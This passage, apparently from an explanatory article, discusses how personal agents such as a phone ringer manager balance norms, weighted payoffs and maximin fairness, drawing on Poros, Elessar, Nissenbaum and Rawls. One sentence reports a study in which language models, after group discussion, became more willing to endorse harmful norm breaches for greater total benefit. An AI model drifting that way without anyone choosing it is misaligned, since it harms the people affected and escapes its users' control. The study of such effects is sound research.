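Critics of norm-following can point out that the agent avoided comparing Bob's need with Charlie's annoyance only because the developer had already compared them. The developer put emergencies above quiet in meetings, and so judged that help for Bob matters more than peace for Charlie and Dave.

A defender can accept this and still see an advantage in people making the comparison in advance and in general terms. Those who have to live with the result can then discuss it, which they can't do if the phone makes the comparison privately on each call. The ranking can also become part of the norm. Ajmeri's 2019 dissertation, *Engineering Multiagent Systems for Ethics Aware and Privacy Respecting Social Computing*, describes how "ignore calls in meetings" can turn into "ignore calls in meetings unless they are urgent" once people see a good reason for an exception.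 His group had also developed Coco, a formal method for working out, while a program runs, which of several conflicting commitments prevail.

This works well for car accidents, because almost everyone would rank them the same way. It works less well if Bob has locked himself out of his apartment, or if Alice's mother is calling from a hospital waiting room with a question that could wait an hour. Each case seems to need another exception, and each exception makes it harder for Charlie to predict what Alice's phone will do.

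Van Riemsdijk and colleagues would have the agent consider the value that a norm protects. When the second parent takes the child shopping, the child has left the permitted area but is still safe, so the agent may reconsider whether to send the alert. They would also let an agent break a norm for a higher value. After an accident, it could release its user's medical data to someone who can help but has no medical certificate. This avoids a long list of exceptions, but people can then predict what the agent will do only if they know how it interprets and ranks values. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues therefore propose that the agent be transparent and warn people of a likely violation early enough for them to choose what to do. This is practical for a planned trip, but when a phone rings, there are only a few seconds for the warning and the choice.

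### When the norm itself is unfair

Suppose everyone at Alice's company accepts that managers' phones may ring in meetings, while Dave, the most junior employee, must keep his silent even when his child is ill. An agent that simply follows the setting's norms would enforce this one against Dave, its own user, and would appear to comply perfectly if nobody dared to complain.

Nissenbaum's theory addresses this kind of case by requiring information to follow legitimate norms, not merely established ones. She judges norms by the purposes and values of their context. In a passage from her book *Privacy in Context*, reproduced by the American university networking consortium Internet2, she writes that expectations about information rest on moral and political principles as well as on habit and convention. The same reasoning applies to the ringer. If the purpose of quiet is to let people work together,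 a manager's ringtone defeats it as much as Dave's would.

But Nissenbaum acknowledges that people often disagree most about a context's purposes. In healthcare, for example, they dispute whether prevention matters more than cure, and whether care should depend on need alone. An agent cannot look up which norms are legitimate, so someone has to make that judgment for it.

Powerful parties may try to define a setting's norms in their own favor. In 2012 the Obama White House proposed that companies handle personal data in ways consistent with the context in which consumers had provided it. *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy* (Nissenbaum, 2015) examined companies' comments on privacy policy and found that some defined context by their business models, so that new services would shape people's expectations instead of having to meet them. On that interpretation, respecting context changes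 very little. The same could happen with personal agents. If every assistant told callers whom its user was meeting, people would come to expect it, and developers could then defend the practice as a norm. Nissenbaum proposes defining contexts by social domains, such as friendship or work, rather than by the products people use in them.

An article on *the danger of contextual integrity* argues that this remedy may fail in court because a theory with so many parts favors the side with more money and experience, usually the company. That prediction is about litigation, but a large developer has a similar advantage over a bystander such as Charlie, who has no say in how the developer interprets the norms of his workplace.

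Van Riemsdijk and colleagues would add higher-level moral norms that nobody may override. These would prevent a school, for instance, from using a child's location tracker to check whether the child was skipping classes. They concede that letting people change an agent's norms also creates more opportunities for abuse, and they doubt that anyone will ever solve these ethical problems completely.

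### When there is no settled norm

Nissenbaum notes that norms govern behavior closely in a courtroom but can be quite unspecific at a social event. Suppose Bob's casual call comes while Alice is having dinner with Charlie and Dave. Some groups of friends answer calls at the table and others consider it rude, so the agent cannot tell what to do from the setting alone. Calls made by software are newer, and the businesses that hung up on Muse may have had no established idea of what they and such a caller owed each other.

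One option is to permit whatever no norm forbids. Nissenbaum comes close to this when she counts information flows as appropriate if they conform to the norms "or at least do not contravene" them. This rule always gives an answer, but it favors new practices, because people have not yet had time to form expectations that an agent could violate.

Another approach is to find out what people expect. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues want agents to observe people and propose new norms to them, although people may have to explicitly state norms that affect safety. Agents can also learn norms from sanctions. Ajmeri and colleagues suggest starting an agent with norms based on surveys, such as one by Fogués and colleagues on how to share information that concerns several people. A survey would be a reasonable starting point for dinner with strangers, but Charlie and Dave may not share the majority's view.

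Surveys do not help with the raw data that agents collect to recognize a situation. Murukannaiah and Singh's ringer manager, for example, can use the phone's microphone to determine whether a room is quiet. People have expectations about who may learn that Alice is meeting Charlie, but hardly any about the sound levels or GPS coordinates from which a program might infer it. Nissenbaum considers this a serious problem for her theory. Such data appear to have no meaning until someone analyzes them, so privacy norms do not cover them at all, and she thinks it is too early to announce a solution.

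A settled norm can still permit several actions. The commitment to Charlie and Dave allows both silence and vibration, and van Riemsdijk and colleagues suggest that an agent could learn to choose among such options for efficiency or its user's satisfaction. An agent that only follows norms would not favor silence over vibration, even if Charlie finds the buzzing of a phone on the table almost as distracting as a ringtone.

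## Weighing the interests of everyone affected

An agent that weighs everyone's interests can choose between silence and vibration even when the norms permit both. It estimates how good each option would be for each person and picks the one with the highest total.

This approach accounts for how much something matters to a person. If Bob has locked himself out of his apartment, his call is more important than a chat and less important than one after a car accident. The agent can work out whether the call justifies disturbing a meeting if it has a number for the call's importance that falls between those for the other two, so it doesn't need another exception.

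The most detailed version of this view for the phone ringer is Poros, which Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues (2018) present in *Robust Norm Emergence by Revealing and Reasoning about Context*. They define social experience, the total that the agent tries to maximize, as a weighted sum of payoffs, where a payoff is a number for how good or bad an outcome is for one person:

E(a) = w₁ × p₁(a) + w₂ × p₂(a) + … + wₙ × pₙ(a)

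Here p₁(a) is the payoff of action *a* for the first person, and w₁ is the weight the agent gives that person. Poros has three weighting schemes. A pragmatic agent gives everyone equal weight, a selfish agent gives its user far more weight than anyone else, and a considerate agent gives the people near the phone more weight than its user.

### The payoffs in Poros

The first table shows the payoffs for the person whose phone it is (the callee) and for the caller.

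| Whose payoff | What happens | Casual call | Urgent call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callee, when family, a friend or a coworker calls | Answered | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| | Ignored | 0.00 | −0.50 |
| Callee, when a stranger calls | Answered | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| | Ignored | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Caller | Answered | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| | Ignored | −0.50 | −1.00 |

The payoff for a neighbor, meaning anyone near the phone, depends on the place.

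| What happens | Emergency room | Home | Library | Meeting | Party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered | 1.00 | 0.67 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.33 |
| Ignored | −1.00 | −0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The tables simplify the problem. They include only two actions, so the agent cannot vibrate or send Bob a message, and ringing counts as answering. Alice's payoff does not depend on where she is, so she gains 0.50 from a chat with Bob even in an important meeting. Yet the same research group lists working uninterrupted among her goals.

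### Bob's call with equal weights

Suppose Alice's agent is pragmatic, so every weight is 1 and it adds up the payoffs. Each sum below lists Alice's payoff first, then Bob's, then those of the coworkers in the room.

| Bob's call | Ring | Stay silent | Better total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent, with Charlie in the room | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | −0.5 − 1 + 1 = −0.5 | Ring |
| Urgent, with Charlie and Dave in the room | 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0 | −0.5 − 1 + 1 + 1 = 0.5 | Stay silent |
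| Casual, with Charlie in the room | 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0 | 0 − 0.5 + 1 = 0.5 | Stay silent |
| Casual, with Charlie and Dave in the room | 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 − 1 = −1 | 0 − 0.5 + 1 + 1 = 1.5 | Stay silent |

When only Charlie is there, the agent lets the phone ring for the accident and silences it for the chat, as most people would want. Once Dave joins the meeting, the agent silences the phone for the accident too. Bob needs help just as much as before, but adding a second person who would rather not hear a phone is enough to outweigh that need.

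Whether the phone should ring depends on the coworkers' combined weight, W. For the urgent call, ringing scores 2 − W and silence scores −1.5 + W, so the phone should ring only if W is less than 1.75. If each coworker has a weight of 1, it should ring when there is one coworker and stay silent when there are two. For the casual call the limit is 0.75, so even one coworker is enough to keep the phone silent.

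The result with two coworkers depends on counting them separately. If the agent instead averages the neighbors' payoffs and counts the average as one person's payoff, W stays at 1 however many people are in the room, and the phone always rings for Bob's accident. But then a full concert hall counts no more than a single coworker. Averaging over all the stakeholders, including Alice and Bob, doesn't change the choice, because it divides both totals by the same number.

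Another formula merges everyone except the user into one number. It is still a weighted sum, and *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation*, a 2022 paper, gives it as follows for agents that learn from rewards:

U = r × cos θ + r̄ × sin θ

Here r is the agent's own reward, r̄ is a statistic that summarizes everyone else's, and the angle θ sets the balance between them. At 0° only the agent's own reward counts, and at 45° r and r̄ count equally. If Alice's agent used 45° and took the mean of the others' payoffs as r̄, then with both coworkers present her phone would ring for the accident and stay silent for the chat. It would ring for the accident with up to six coworkers in the room. With seven, ringing and staying silent would tie, and with more the phone would stay silent.

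The tables also imply how sure the agent must be that a call is urgent before letting the phone ring. If the chance of an emergency is *p* and only Charlie is present, the expected total is *p* for ringing and 0.5 − *p* for silence, so the phone should ring if the chance is above one in four. This threshold is far stricter than the earlier one of one in a hundred, which was based on the assumption that missing an emergency was a hundred times as bad as disturbing a meeting. If Dave is there too, the phone should not ring even if the emergency is certain.

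An agent that could set the phone to vibrate would avoid much of this conflict. Suppose Alice notices the vibration and answers, so that she and Bob each get a payoff of 1. With two coworkers, vibrating would then be better than silence as long as each coworker's payoff was above −0.75. Some of the hard choices in Poros arise only because the simulated phone has no vibrate setting.

### How the agent learns from sanctions

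A Poros agent starts with fixed norms for places and callers rather than by calculating totals. Under these norms, phone owners should answer calls in an emergency room, at home and at a party, and ignore them in a library or a meeting. They should answer every call from family, friends and coworkers, but answer strangers only if the call is urgent. When the norms conflict, as they do when Bob calls during the meeting, the agent at this stage chooses at random. Because the norm for friends also covers casual calls, the agent treats Bob's call to chat the same as his call about an accident.

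After each call, the agent records the context, its user's goal, what it did, which norms applied and what sanctions followed. Once it has enough records, it uses linear regression to predict the social experience each action would produce in the current context. It usually chooses the action with the higher prediction, but occasionally picks one at random to gather evidence about options it would otherwise never try.

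Poros differs in that its agents also reveal their reasons. Suppose Alice's phone rings in the meeting because of Bob's accident. Her agent tells Charlie's and Dave's agents that the caller is a friend and that the call is urgent. Charlie's agent then considers whether it would have let the phone ring in the same circumstances, and sanctions Alice's agent on Charlie's behalf only if it would not have. Without the explanation, Charlie's agent would have known only that a phone rang in a meeting. If the phone stays silent, Alice's agent can likewise tell Bob's where she is and how the people around her are related to her, so that Bob's agent can judge the decision too.

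Over many calls, the agents can learn the exception for urgent calls from one another's reactions, so a developer doesn't have to write it. This partly answers the objection that agents can follow norms only if someone anticipates every case.

In the simulation, agents always reveal the context. The payoff tables include no penalty for this, so telling a whole meeting about Bob's call is not penalized even if he would mind. Ajmeri and colleagues acknowledge that constant disclosure threatens privacy and that an agent should ideally choose what to reveal, but they leave that choice to later research.

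### What the simulation found

To test Poros, Ajmeri and colleagues simulated societies of 250 or 1,000 agents for 3,000 steps. The agents moved between homes, parties, meetings, a library and an emergency room, staying about 60 steps in each place, and called one another. Each agent had its own circles of family, friends and coworkers, and everyone else was a stranger.

The researchers compared three types of agent. Fixed agents followed the starting norms throughout and chose at random when these conflicted. Sanctioning agents learned from sanctions but did not explain their decisions, and they judged other agents by the starting norms. Poros agents learned from sanctions, explained their decisions and took other agents' explanations into account.

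The table shows the results for a large, dense network of 1,000 pragmatic agents, with 20 circles of each kind and about 50 agents in each circle. Cohesion is the share of actions that the people affected regard as complying with the norms. In these results, their agents made that judgment for them.

| Agent type | Social experience | Cohesion |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.56 | 52.7% |
| Sanctioning | 1.21 | 63.5% |
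| Poros | 2.19 | 83.2% |

All three types scored the same for the first 1,000 steps, while the learning agents were still collecting records. Then the Sanctioning agents gradually improved, and the Poros agents improved much more. The results were nearly identical in smaller and sparser networks. The differences between Poros and the other two types were statistically significant.

The absolute level of cohesion is less certain than the ranking. In *Socially Intelligent Genetic Agents for the Emergence of Explicit Norms*, Agrawal, Ajmeri and Singh (2022) reran Poros to compare it with their own agents and measured 74.25% cohesion after 3,000 steps.

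### Why the considerate agents did worst

The same experiment compared the three weighting schemes in a network of 250 agents, also with about 50 to a circle.

| Weighting | Sanctioning agents: experience | Sanctioning agents: cohesion | Poros agents: experience | Poros agents: cohesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | 1.11 | 61.2% | 2.14 | 82.0% |
| Selfish | 1.22 | 63.5% | 2.13 | 82.0% |
| Considerate | −0.33 | 41.3% | −0.14 | 48.4% |

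The considerate agents did worse than the Fixed agents in the same network, which settled conflicts by coin toss and scored 0.53 and 52.1%. Ajmeri and colleagues explain that the considerate agents gave so much weight to the neighbors that they ignored calls they should have answered. In the ringer example, if Charlie's weight is 3 and Alice's and Bob's are each 1, ringing for the accident scores 1 + 1 − 3 = −1 and silence scores −0.5 − 1 + 3 = 1.5. The agent therefore keeps the phone silent to avoid briefly annoying Charlie, and Bob doesn't get help.

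This finding applies to a kind of consideration that favors the people in the room. Alice's phone affects Bob as much as Charlie, but Bob isn't in the room. Agrawal and colleagues define "considerate" differently, as giving weight only to the payoffs of other people, including the caller. Their considerate agents scored 1.93 when they could explain themselves, almost the same as the 1.94 of pragmatic agents. Without explanations they scored 0.97, again the lowest of the three schemes, but by a much smaller margin than in Poros.

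The scores of different schemes are also not strictly comparable, because each society computes social experience with its own weights. The score of −0.14 counts neighbors heavily, while the score of 2.14 counts everyone equally. Cohesion uses no weights, and it fell sharply too, so the considerate agents probably did behave in ways that more agents objected to.

The selfish agents did about as well as the pragmatic ones, and the selfish Sanctioning agents did slightly better. According to the payoff tables, an agent that cares only about Alice should answer every call except a casual one from a stranger, so it should answer even when Bob calls to chat during a meeting. If such an agent scores as well as one that gives Charlie and Dave equal weight, the simulation provides little evidence that weighing other people's interests improves how an agent treats them. Most of the benefit seems to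 come from answering calls, which usually suits both caller and callee.

### How far to trust the scores

Neighbors of Poros agents receive payoffs from a different table. With Fixed and Sanctioning agents, a neighbor in a meeting always gets −1 when the phone rings. With Poros agents, a neighbor gets the higher of the two payoffs for that place if they would have done the same after learning the context, and the lower one otherwise.

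If Bob's urgent call comes when only Charlie is in the room and Alice's Sanctioning agent rings, the total is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If Alice instead has a Poros agent that rings, and Charlie's agent accepts the reason, the total is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Charlie hears the same ring in both cases. The extra 2 points come entirely from the assumption that an accepted explanation makes a ring as pleasant for him as the quiet he had expected.

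On average, Poros agents scored 0.98 more than Sanctioning agents in the large dense network. Some of this difference may come from better decisions and some from the more generous payoff table. The paper includes no run in which Poros agents kept the ordinary neighbor payoffs, so the two effects cannot be separated. The cohesion comparison has a similar weakness, because the neighbors of Poros agents took the explanation into account when judging actions, while the neighbors of Sanctioning agents applied fixed norms. The simulation also relies on an assumption about whether real people excuse an intrusion once they know the reason, so it cannot test this.

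It is also unclear exactly what the scores measure. Ajmeri and colleagues describe social experience in the pragmatic society as an average of everyone's payoffs, but no payoff in the tables is higher than 1, so a score of 2.19 must be some kind of sum. If the neighbors count together as one person, the maximum is 3, which fits the results. Counting every neighbor separately fits less well, because circles in the dense networks had five times as many members as those in the sparse ones. The totals for crowded rooms should then have differed noticeably, but the large dense and large sparse networks both scored 2.19.

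The two ways of counting give different results for Bob's accident when both coworkers are present. A developer copying Poros would have to choose one, and the published scores do not show what would happen under the other.

No real users took part in the study. Ajmeri and colleagues say it is hard to test such agents with people across many contexts and to find out reliably what users prefer. In later work on the *Elessar* framework, the same group based its simulations on a survey of users' values and attitudes. The ringer payoffs are not based on such a survey. Agrawal and colleagues, who use nearly the same payoffs, describe them as "manually created" and partly adapted from earlier publications.

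Changing such numbers can reverse a decision. In Poros, Alice's payoff is 0.25 higher if she ignores a stranger's casual call than if she answers it. Agrawal and colleagues raised that difference to 3. Suppose a stranger calls to sell Alice something while she is at home with her mother. With the Poros payoffs, answering scores 0 + 0.5 + 0.67 = 1.17 and ignoring the call scores 0.25 − 0.5 − 0.33 = −0.58, so the phone should ring. With Agrawal and colleagues' payoffs, answering scores −0.33 and ignoring scores 0.67, so the phone should stay silent.

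Agrawal and colleagues also ran their own simulation with the original Poros payoffs, and agents with explanations still scored best. The ranking of agent types may therefore be fairly stable, even if nobody can say what the phone should do about a particular call.

### Who sets the weights

In Poros, the weights reflect the attitude of the agent's user. If Alice is selfish, her agent gives Charlie little weight, and if she is pragmatic, it gives him as much weight as it gives her. Charlie's treatment therefore depends on whose phone is ringing, even though the noise and his interest in quiet are the same.

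One reason to leave the choice to Alice is that her colleagues will blame her, not the developer, for what the agent does, just as Resy banned the user whose agent kept checking its tables. She also knows her relationships better than a developer does. And she may stop using an agent whose weights she rejects, and then it would no longer protect the other people affected.

But a user who can set everyone else's weight to almost zero can turn a socially intelligent agent into an ordinary one that serves only her. The strangers in the theater are most at risk because they cannot penalize her later. A developer could prevent this by setting a minimum weight for other people, but would then be deciding how much Charlie's comfort matters without asking him.

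Equal weights are neutral only if the payoffs are neutral too. Doubling all of Charlie's payoffs has the same effect on the total as doubling his weight, so whoever writes the payoff table is also setting weights. Users are less likely to notice this in the table than in a setting labeled "selfish."

A worked example in Ajmeri's 2019 dissertation shows how much can depend on one weight. Frank, a high school student, is having pizza with his uncle Harold, an intelligence analyst who values privacy. Frank's location-sharing app can share this with everyone, with Frank and Harold's mutual friends, or only with Frank's mother, Grace. Yumbo, a framework that Ajmeri developed after Poros, rates how each option affects each person's values, such as pleasure, recognition and privacy. It then rescales the ratings and adds up how far each option falls short of the best rating, so a lower total is better.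 Because Harold is cautious, Ajmeri gives his privacy a weight of 3 and everything else a weight of 1.

| Who learns where they are | Shortfall if Harold's privacy has a weight of 3 | Shortfall if it has a weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Common friends | 4 | 2 |
| Only Grace | 3 | 3 |

(The dissertation prints 0.4 and 0.3 for the last two options in the first case, but its own formula gives 4 and 3.)

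Telling only Grace scores best when Harold's privacy has the higher weight. With equal weights, or any weight on his privacy below 2.5, the best score goes to telling everyone where Harold, an intelligence analyst, is eating lunch. Most people would probably agree that his privacy deserves extra weight here, but Ajmeri supplied that weight as an input to the calculation.

Giving more weight to people who care more also encourages people to exaggerate. If Charlie learns that agents favor people who report a strong dislike of noise, he has a reason to overstate his own. An agent that learns from sanctions has a similar problem even if nobody is dishonest. If Charlie scowls at every ring and Dave hides his annoyance, the agent will infer that Dave minds less.

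Assistants built on language models have to trade one person's interests against another's, usually without a table of weights that a user could inspect. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on moral dilemmas, alone and in groups, and found that discussion made them more willing to endorse a harmful breach of a norm for the sake of a greater total benefit, as it does with people. If this carries over to personal agents, Alice's agent could give Charlie's interests a different weight after consulting Bob's agent than it would when deciding alone, without anyone having chosen that weight.

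### Whether payoffs can be compared between people

Adding payoffs assumes that a point represents the same amount of benefit or harm for everyone. In the Poros tables, Bob's payoff drops from 1 to −1 if Alice ignores his urgent call, and Charlie's drops from 1 to −1 if a phone rings in his meeting. The tables therefore assign the same loss to being left without help after a car accident and to hearing a ringtone at work. This is the main reason two coworkers' payoffs can outweigh Bob's.

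Assigning a more realistic cost to ignoring Bob's emergency would help, but enough other people could still outweigh it. If the cost to him were 10 instead of 1, the phone would ring with up to six coworkers in the room but stay silent with seven. If 400 people in a theater each counted as much as a coworker, the cost to Bob would have to be almost 800 before the phone should ring.

Supporters of weighing can reply that the numbers for the audience are wrong too. The annoyance lasts a few seconds, so it should count for a tiny fraction of a point, and with accurate numbers the phone would ring. Critics can object that no number of brief annoyances adds up to a reason to abandon an injured person, because nobody in the theater suffers anything close to what Bob does. Better numbers can make the difficult case rarer, but in a simple sum a large enough crowd can always outweigh him.

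A deeper difficulty is finding the right numbers. Bob's choices can show that he would much rather get through after an accident than when he wants to chat, but not how his distress compares with Charlie's annoyance. If a developer doubled all of Bob's payoffs, the new numbers would describe his preferences just as accurately. But with Charlie and Dave in the meeting, ringing for the accident would now score 1 + 2 − 2 = 1 and silence −0.5 − 2 + 2 = −0.5, so the phone would ring. The decision therefore depends on the scale chosen for Bob's payoffs, which his behavior cannot determine.

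One response is to put everyone on the same scale by rule, as Yumbo does when it rescales ratings so that the best available option counts as 1 and the worst as 0. If a developer rescaled each person's ringer payoffs this way, nobody could gain influence by having larger numbers. But with only two options, each person would give one point to the option they preferred, and the weighted sum would become a vote. Alice and Bob would outvote Charlie whether Bob had crashed his car or wanted to chat, so the phone would ring in both cases. With Dave present, both votes would be tied. Rescaling this way discards how much each person cares, which weighing interests was supposed to take into account.

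Another response is that people make such comparisons all the time and often agree. Almost everyone accepts that a person who needs help after an accident has more at stake than a person who hears a phone ring, even though nobody can measure either on a common scale. This supports weighing interests when the difference is large, but not the precision of the Poros tables, where a difference of half a point can change whether the phone rings. An agent with rough estimates could reasonably act on a total only if every plausible set of numbers gave the same result. Otherwise, it could ask Alice or follow the norm of the setting.

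### Who bears the cost of a better total

Even if the numbers were right, a total does not show how the payoffs are distributed. When the phone stays silent for Bob's accident with both coworkers present, the total of 0.5 consists of 1 each for Charlie and Dave, −0.5 for Alice and −1 for Bob. The agent would rate this above ringing, which scores 0, although Bob's payoff is the lowest anyone receives in the tables. Ajmeri concedes in the dissertation that maximizing social experience "may not translate to fairness."

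The best argument for maximizing the total is that people switch roles. Charlie is a bystander today and a caller tomorrow, and in the simulation every agent plays all the roles many times. If each person is equally likely to be the caller, the callee or a neighbor, the policy with the highest total also gives each of them the best average result. Someone who did not yet know their role might therefore choose it.

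This works for minor matters that come up often, such as casual calls among coworkers. It is less convincing for a serious accident, which may happen to Bob only once and which a hundred quiet meetings would not make up for. It also fails for people who are always in the same position. If Dave rarely receives calls but sits beside Alice every day, the policy repeatedly burdens him while mostly benefiting others.

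Researchers can at least make such costs visible by reporting each group's payoffs separately, since a single total shows only the net effect. *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience* (2024), a later simulation of agents that explain their actions, reports separate payoffs for the agents that act and those that observe them. Among agents whose users put freedom first, observers got better payoffs under the new method than under the comparison methods, while acting agents got worse ones.

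*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) changes what the agent tries to maximize by combining a weighted sum of its own and other agents' rewards with a preference for fairness. An agent with this preference can turn down a higher total reward if one person would bear too much of the burden.

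## Protecting the person who would fare worst

When both coworkers were in the room, an agent that added up payoffs kept Alice's phone silent after Bob's accident, although this gave Bob the lowest payoff in the tables. An agent that follows maximin instead compares the lowest payoff anyone would receive under each action, and chooses the action for which that payoff is highest.

The idea comes from the American philosopher John Rawls. In *Justice as Fairness* (1958), he argued that a society may allow inequalities only if people can reasonably expect them to work to everyone's advantage, and if the better positions are open to all. Adding up benefits does not guarantee that everyone benefits, because a gain to one person can make up for a loss to another. Charlie's undisturbed meeting does nothing for Bob at the roadside, so Bob still has a complaint even though the total benefit is high.

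Rawls asked what rules people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance," without knowing which position in society they would occupy. He thought they would choose the rules that made the worst position as good as possible, since they might have to spend their lives in it. According to the argument for maximizing the total, they would choose the rules with the best average outcome. Rawls meant his principle for a society's main institutions, but computer scientists later extended it to single decisions by software.

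### Bob's call under maximin

The table applies maximin to the ringer payoffs when only Charlie is in the meeting. Each set of payoffs lists Alice first, then Bob, then Charlie.

| Bob's call | Ring | Worst payoff | Stay silent | Worst payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | −1 (Charlie) | 0, −0.5, 1 | −0.5 (Bob) |
| Urgent | 1, 1, −1 | −1 (Charlie) | −0.5, −1, 1 | −1 (Bob) |

Under maximin, silence is the better choice for the casual call, because Bob's disappointment is milder than Charlie's annoyance. For the urgent call, someone gets −1 either way, so the two options tie under maximin.

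A common tie-break, leximin, compares the next-worst person, then the one after that, until the options differ. The next-worst payoff is 1 if the phone rings for the accident and −0.5 (Alice's) if it stays silent, so the phone should ring. Gibson's *Rawlsian Contractualism and Healthcare Allocation* gives an example in which leximin prefers payoffs of 6, 6 and 2 to payoffs of 55, 5 and 2, although the total falls from 62 to 14.

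Once Dave joins the meeting, the tie-break no longer favors Bob. Ringing gives the two coworkers −1 each, while silence gives Bob −1 and Alice −0.5. The worst payoff is the same either way, but the next-worst is better under silence, so the phone stays silent, as it did when the agent added up all the payoffs.

This happens because the tables give the same value to missing a call about an accident and hearing a ringtone. If missing the call were even slightly worse for Bob than a ring is for a coworker, maximin would let the phone ring whether the room held two people or four hundred. In the theater, summing the losses would favor letting it ring only if Bob's loss were set at almost 800. Maximin therefore works with a much less precise estimate of Bob's loss, as long as the agent can tell who would be worse off.

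However, lowering all of one person's payoffs by the same amount can change the agent's choice under maximin, though not under the sum. If Charlie is having a bad month and a developer lowers all his payoffs by 0.5, the totals for both actions fall equally, so an agent using the sum makes the same choice. Under maximin, ringing for the accident would now leave Charlie at −1.5, so the agent would keep the phone silent. A developer therefore has to decide whether a payoff describes only the effect of the call or how the person is doing overall.

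Maximin also differs from equality. *New Foundations of Ethical Multiagent Systems* (Murukannaiah, Ajmeri and colleagues, 2020) defines egalitarianism as minimizing the disparity in how well a system satisfies people's preferences. With only Charlie present, the gap between the best-off and worst-off person is 1.5 for the casual call and 2 for the urgent one, whatever the phone does, so an agent that considered only this gap could not choose in either case.

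### When the agent is unsure about the emergency

In *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality?*, the economist John Harsanyi (1975) objected that maximin leads to absurd decisions. He imagined a New Yorker choosing between a tedious, badly paid local job and an interesting, well-paid one in Chicago. The Chicago job requires a flight, which has a tiny chance of crashing, so someone who considers only the worst possible outcome has to take the local job. A ringer that reasoned this way would ring for every call, since any call could be an emergency and missing an emergency would be the worst outcome.

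Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, distinguished maximin as a standard for fair distribution from maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty, calling them "two very different things." An agent can use the fairness standard without the rule for uncertainty. It calculates each person's expected payoff, accounting for how likely an emergency is, and then protects whoever has the lowest one.

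Suppose that ignoring the accident gives Bob a payoff of −10 instead of −1, and the chance of an emergency is *p*. Silence then gives Bob an expected payoff of −0.5 × (1 − *p*) − 10*p*, and ringing gives Charlie −1. Bob's payoff is the lower of the two when *p* exceeds 1/19, so the phone should ring only then. This avoids the absurd result, but Harsanyi would still object that the rule ignores everyone else's gains. He thought people behind the veil would maximize expected benefit, which leads back to weighing everyone's interests.

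### Frank and Harold in Times Square

Elessar (Ajmeri et al., 2020) is a framework for agents that consider both how well everyone fares in total and how the worst-off person fares. Its main example again involves Frank, the student with the location-sharing app, and his uncle Harold, who are now in Times Square. Frank enjoys posting where he is and likes the recognition it brings. He has also promised his mother, Grace, to keep her updated on where he is, but Harold has forbidden him to share Harold's location publicly.

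As before, the app can tell everyone, their common friends or only Grace. It chooses with VIKOR, a method that ranks options by how close they come to an ideal in which every person gets the best available result on every value.

1. The agent rates how well each option serves each person's values, here pleasure, privacy, recognition and security. The rating also reflects how well the option complies with norms and what sanctions might follow.
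2. For each value, it finds the best and worst rating among the options.
3. It calculates the loss on each value as weight × (best − actual) ÷ (best − worst). If every option has the same rating, the loss is 0.
4. It adds up all the losses to get S, the total loss.
5. It takes the largest single loss as R.
6. It rescales S and R so that each runs from 0 for the best option to 1 for the worst, and combines them: Q = k × rescaled S + (1 − k) × rescaled R.

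The option with the lowest Q comes first. The table gives the paper's ratings and results, with k set to 0.5.

| | Weight | Everyone | Common friends | Only Grace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank's pleasure | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Frank's privacy | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Frank's recognition | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Frank's security | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Harold's pleasure | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
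| Harold's privacy | 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.50 |
| Harold's recognition | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Harold's security | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **S, total loss** | | 4.50 | 6.00 | 5.00 |
| **R, largest single loss** | | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| **Q** | | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.17 |

If the app tells only Grace, Frank loses 2 on pleasure, 2 on recognition and 1 on security, and Harold loses nothing, so S is 5 and R is 2. If it tells everyone, Frank loses 0.5 but Harold loses 4 on privacy, so S is 4.5 and R is 4. At k = 0.5, telling only Grace wins because its largest single loss (R) is much lower and its total loss (S) is only slightly higher.

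VIKOR accepts the top option outright only if it beats the runner-up by a set threshold or also comes first on both S and R. Telling only Grace leads by 0.33 but doesn't have the best S, so with a threshold above 0.33, the agent could choose any option close enough to the top, including telling everyone.

### What k decides

The app tells everyone when k = 1, because only the total matters, and tells only Grace when k = 0, because only the largest loss matters. The two options tie at k = 0.75. The ratings can't determine the right k, because Frank and Harold could agree on every number in the table and still disagree about how much the largest loss should count. Choosing k is therefore a moral decision, made either by the developer or by whoever controls the setting.

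Unless k is 0, Q lets a large enough advantage in the total outweigh a worse result for the person who loses most. Rawls's maximin doctrine doesn't allow that, though Ajmeri and colleagues say that Q conforms to it.

Another difference is that R measures the largest loss on one value, not the loss of the worst-off person. Frank loses a total of 5 when only Grace knows, more than the 4 Harold loses when everyone knows. In the simulations, the paper measures a person's experience as the weighted sum of their ratings. By that measure, telling only Grace leaves Frank with 0.5 and Harold with 7.5, while telling everyone gives Frank 5 and Harold 1.5. Maximin applied to people would therefore reject telling only Grace. The other two options would tie at 1.5, and the tie-break would favor telling everyone.

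Most people would probably still side with Harold, since missing out on a post seems less serious than exposing someone who has asked for privacy. This suggests that the ratings don't capture why his claim is stronger. A simpler reason is that telling only Grace keeps Frank's promise to her and respects Harold's prohibition, so an agent that followed the applicable norms would have chosen it without calculation.

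### The student survey and the simulations

Ajmeri and colleagues surveyed 58 university students, 81% of them men, to give their simulated users realistic preferences. The students first answered questions about their attitudes to privacy. They then chose who should know their location in eight situations, including a graduation ceremony, a library, a hurricane, a bar they had entered with a fake ID and a drug rehabilitation center. The options were everyone, friends, companions or nobody. The students chose again after learning which values each choice would promote or harm.

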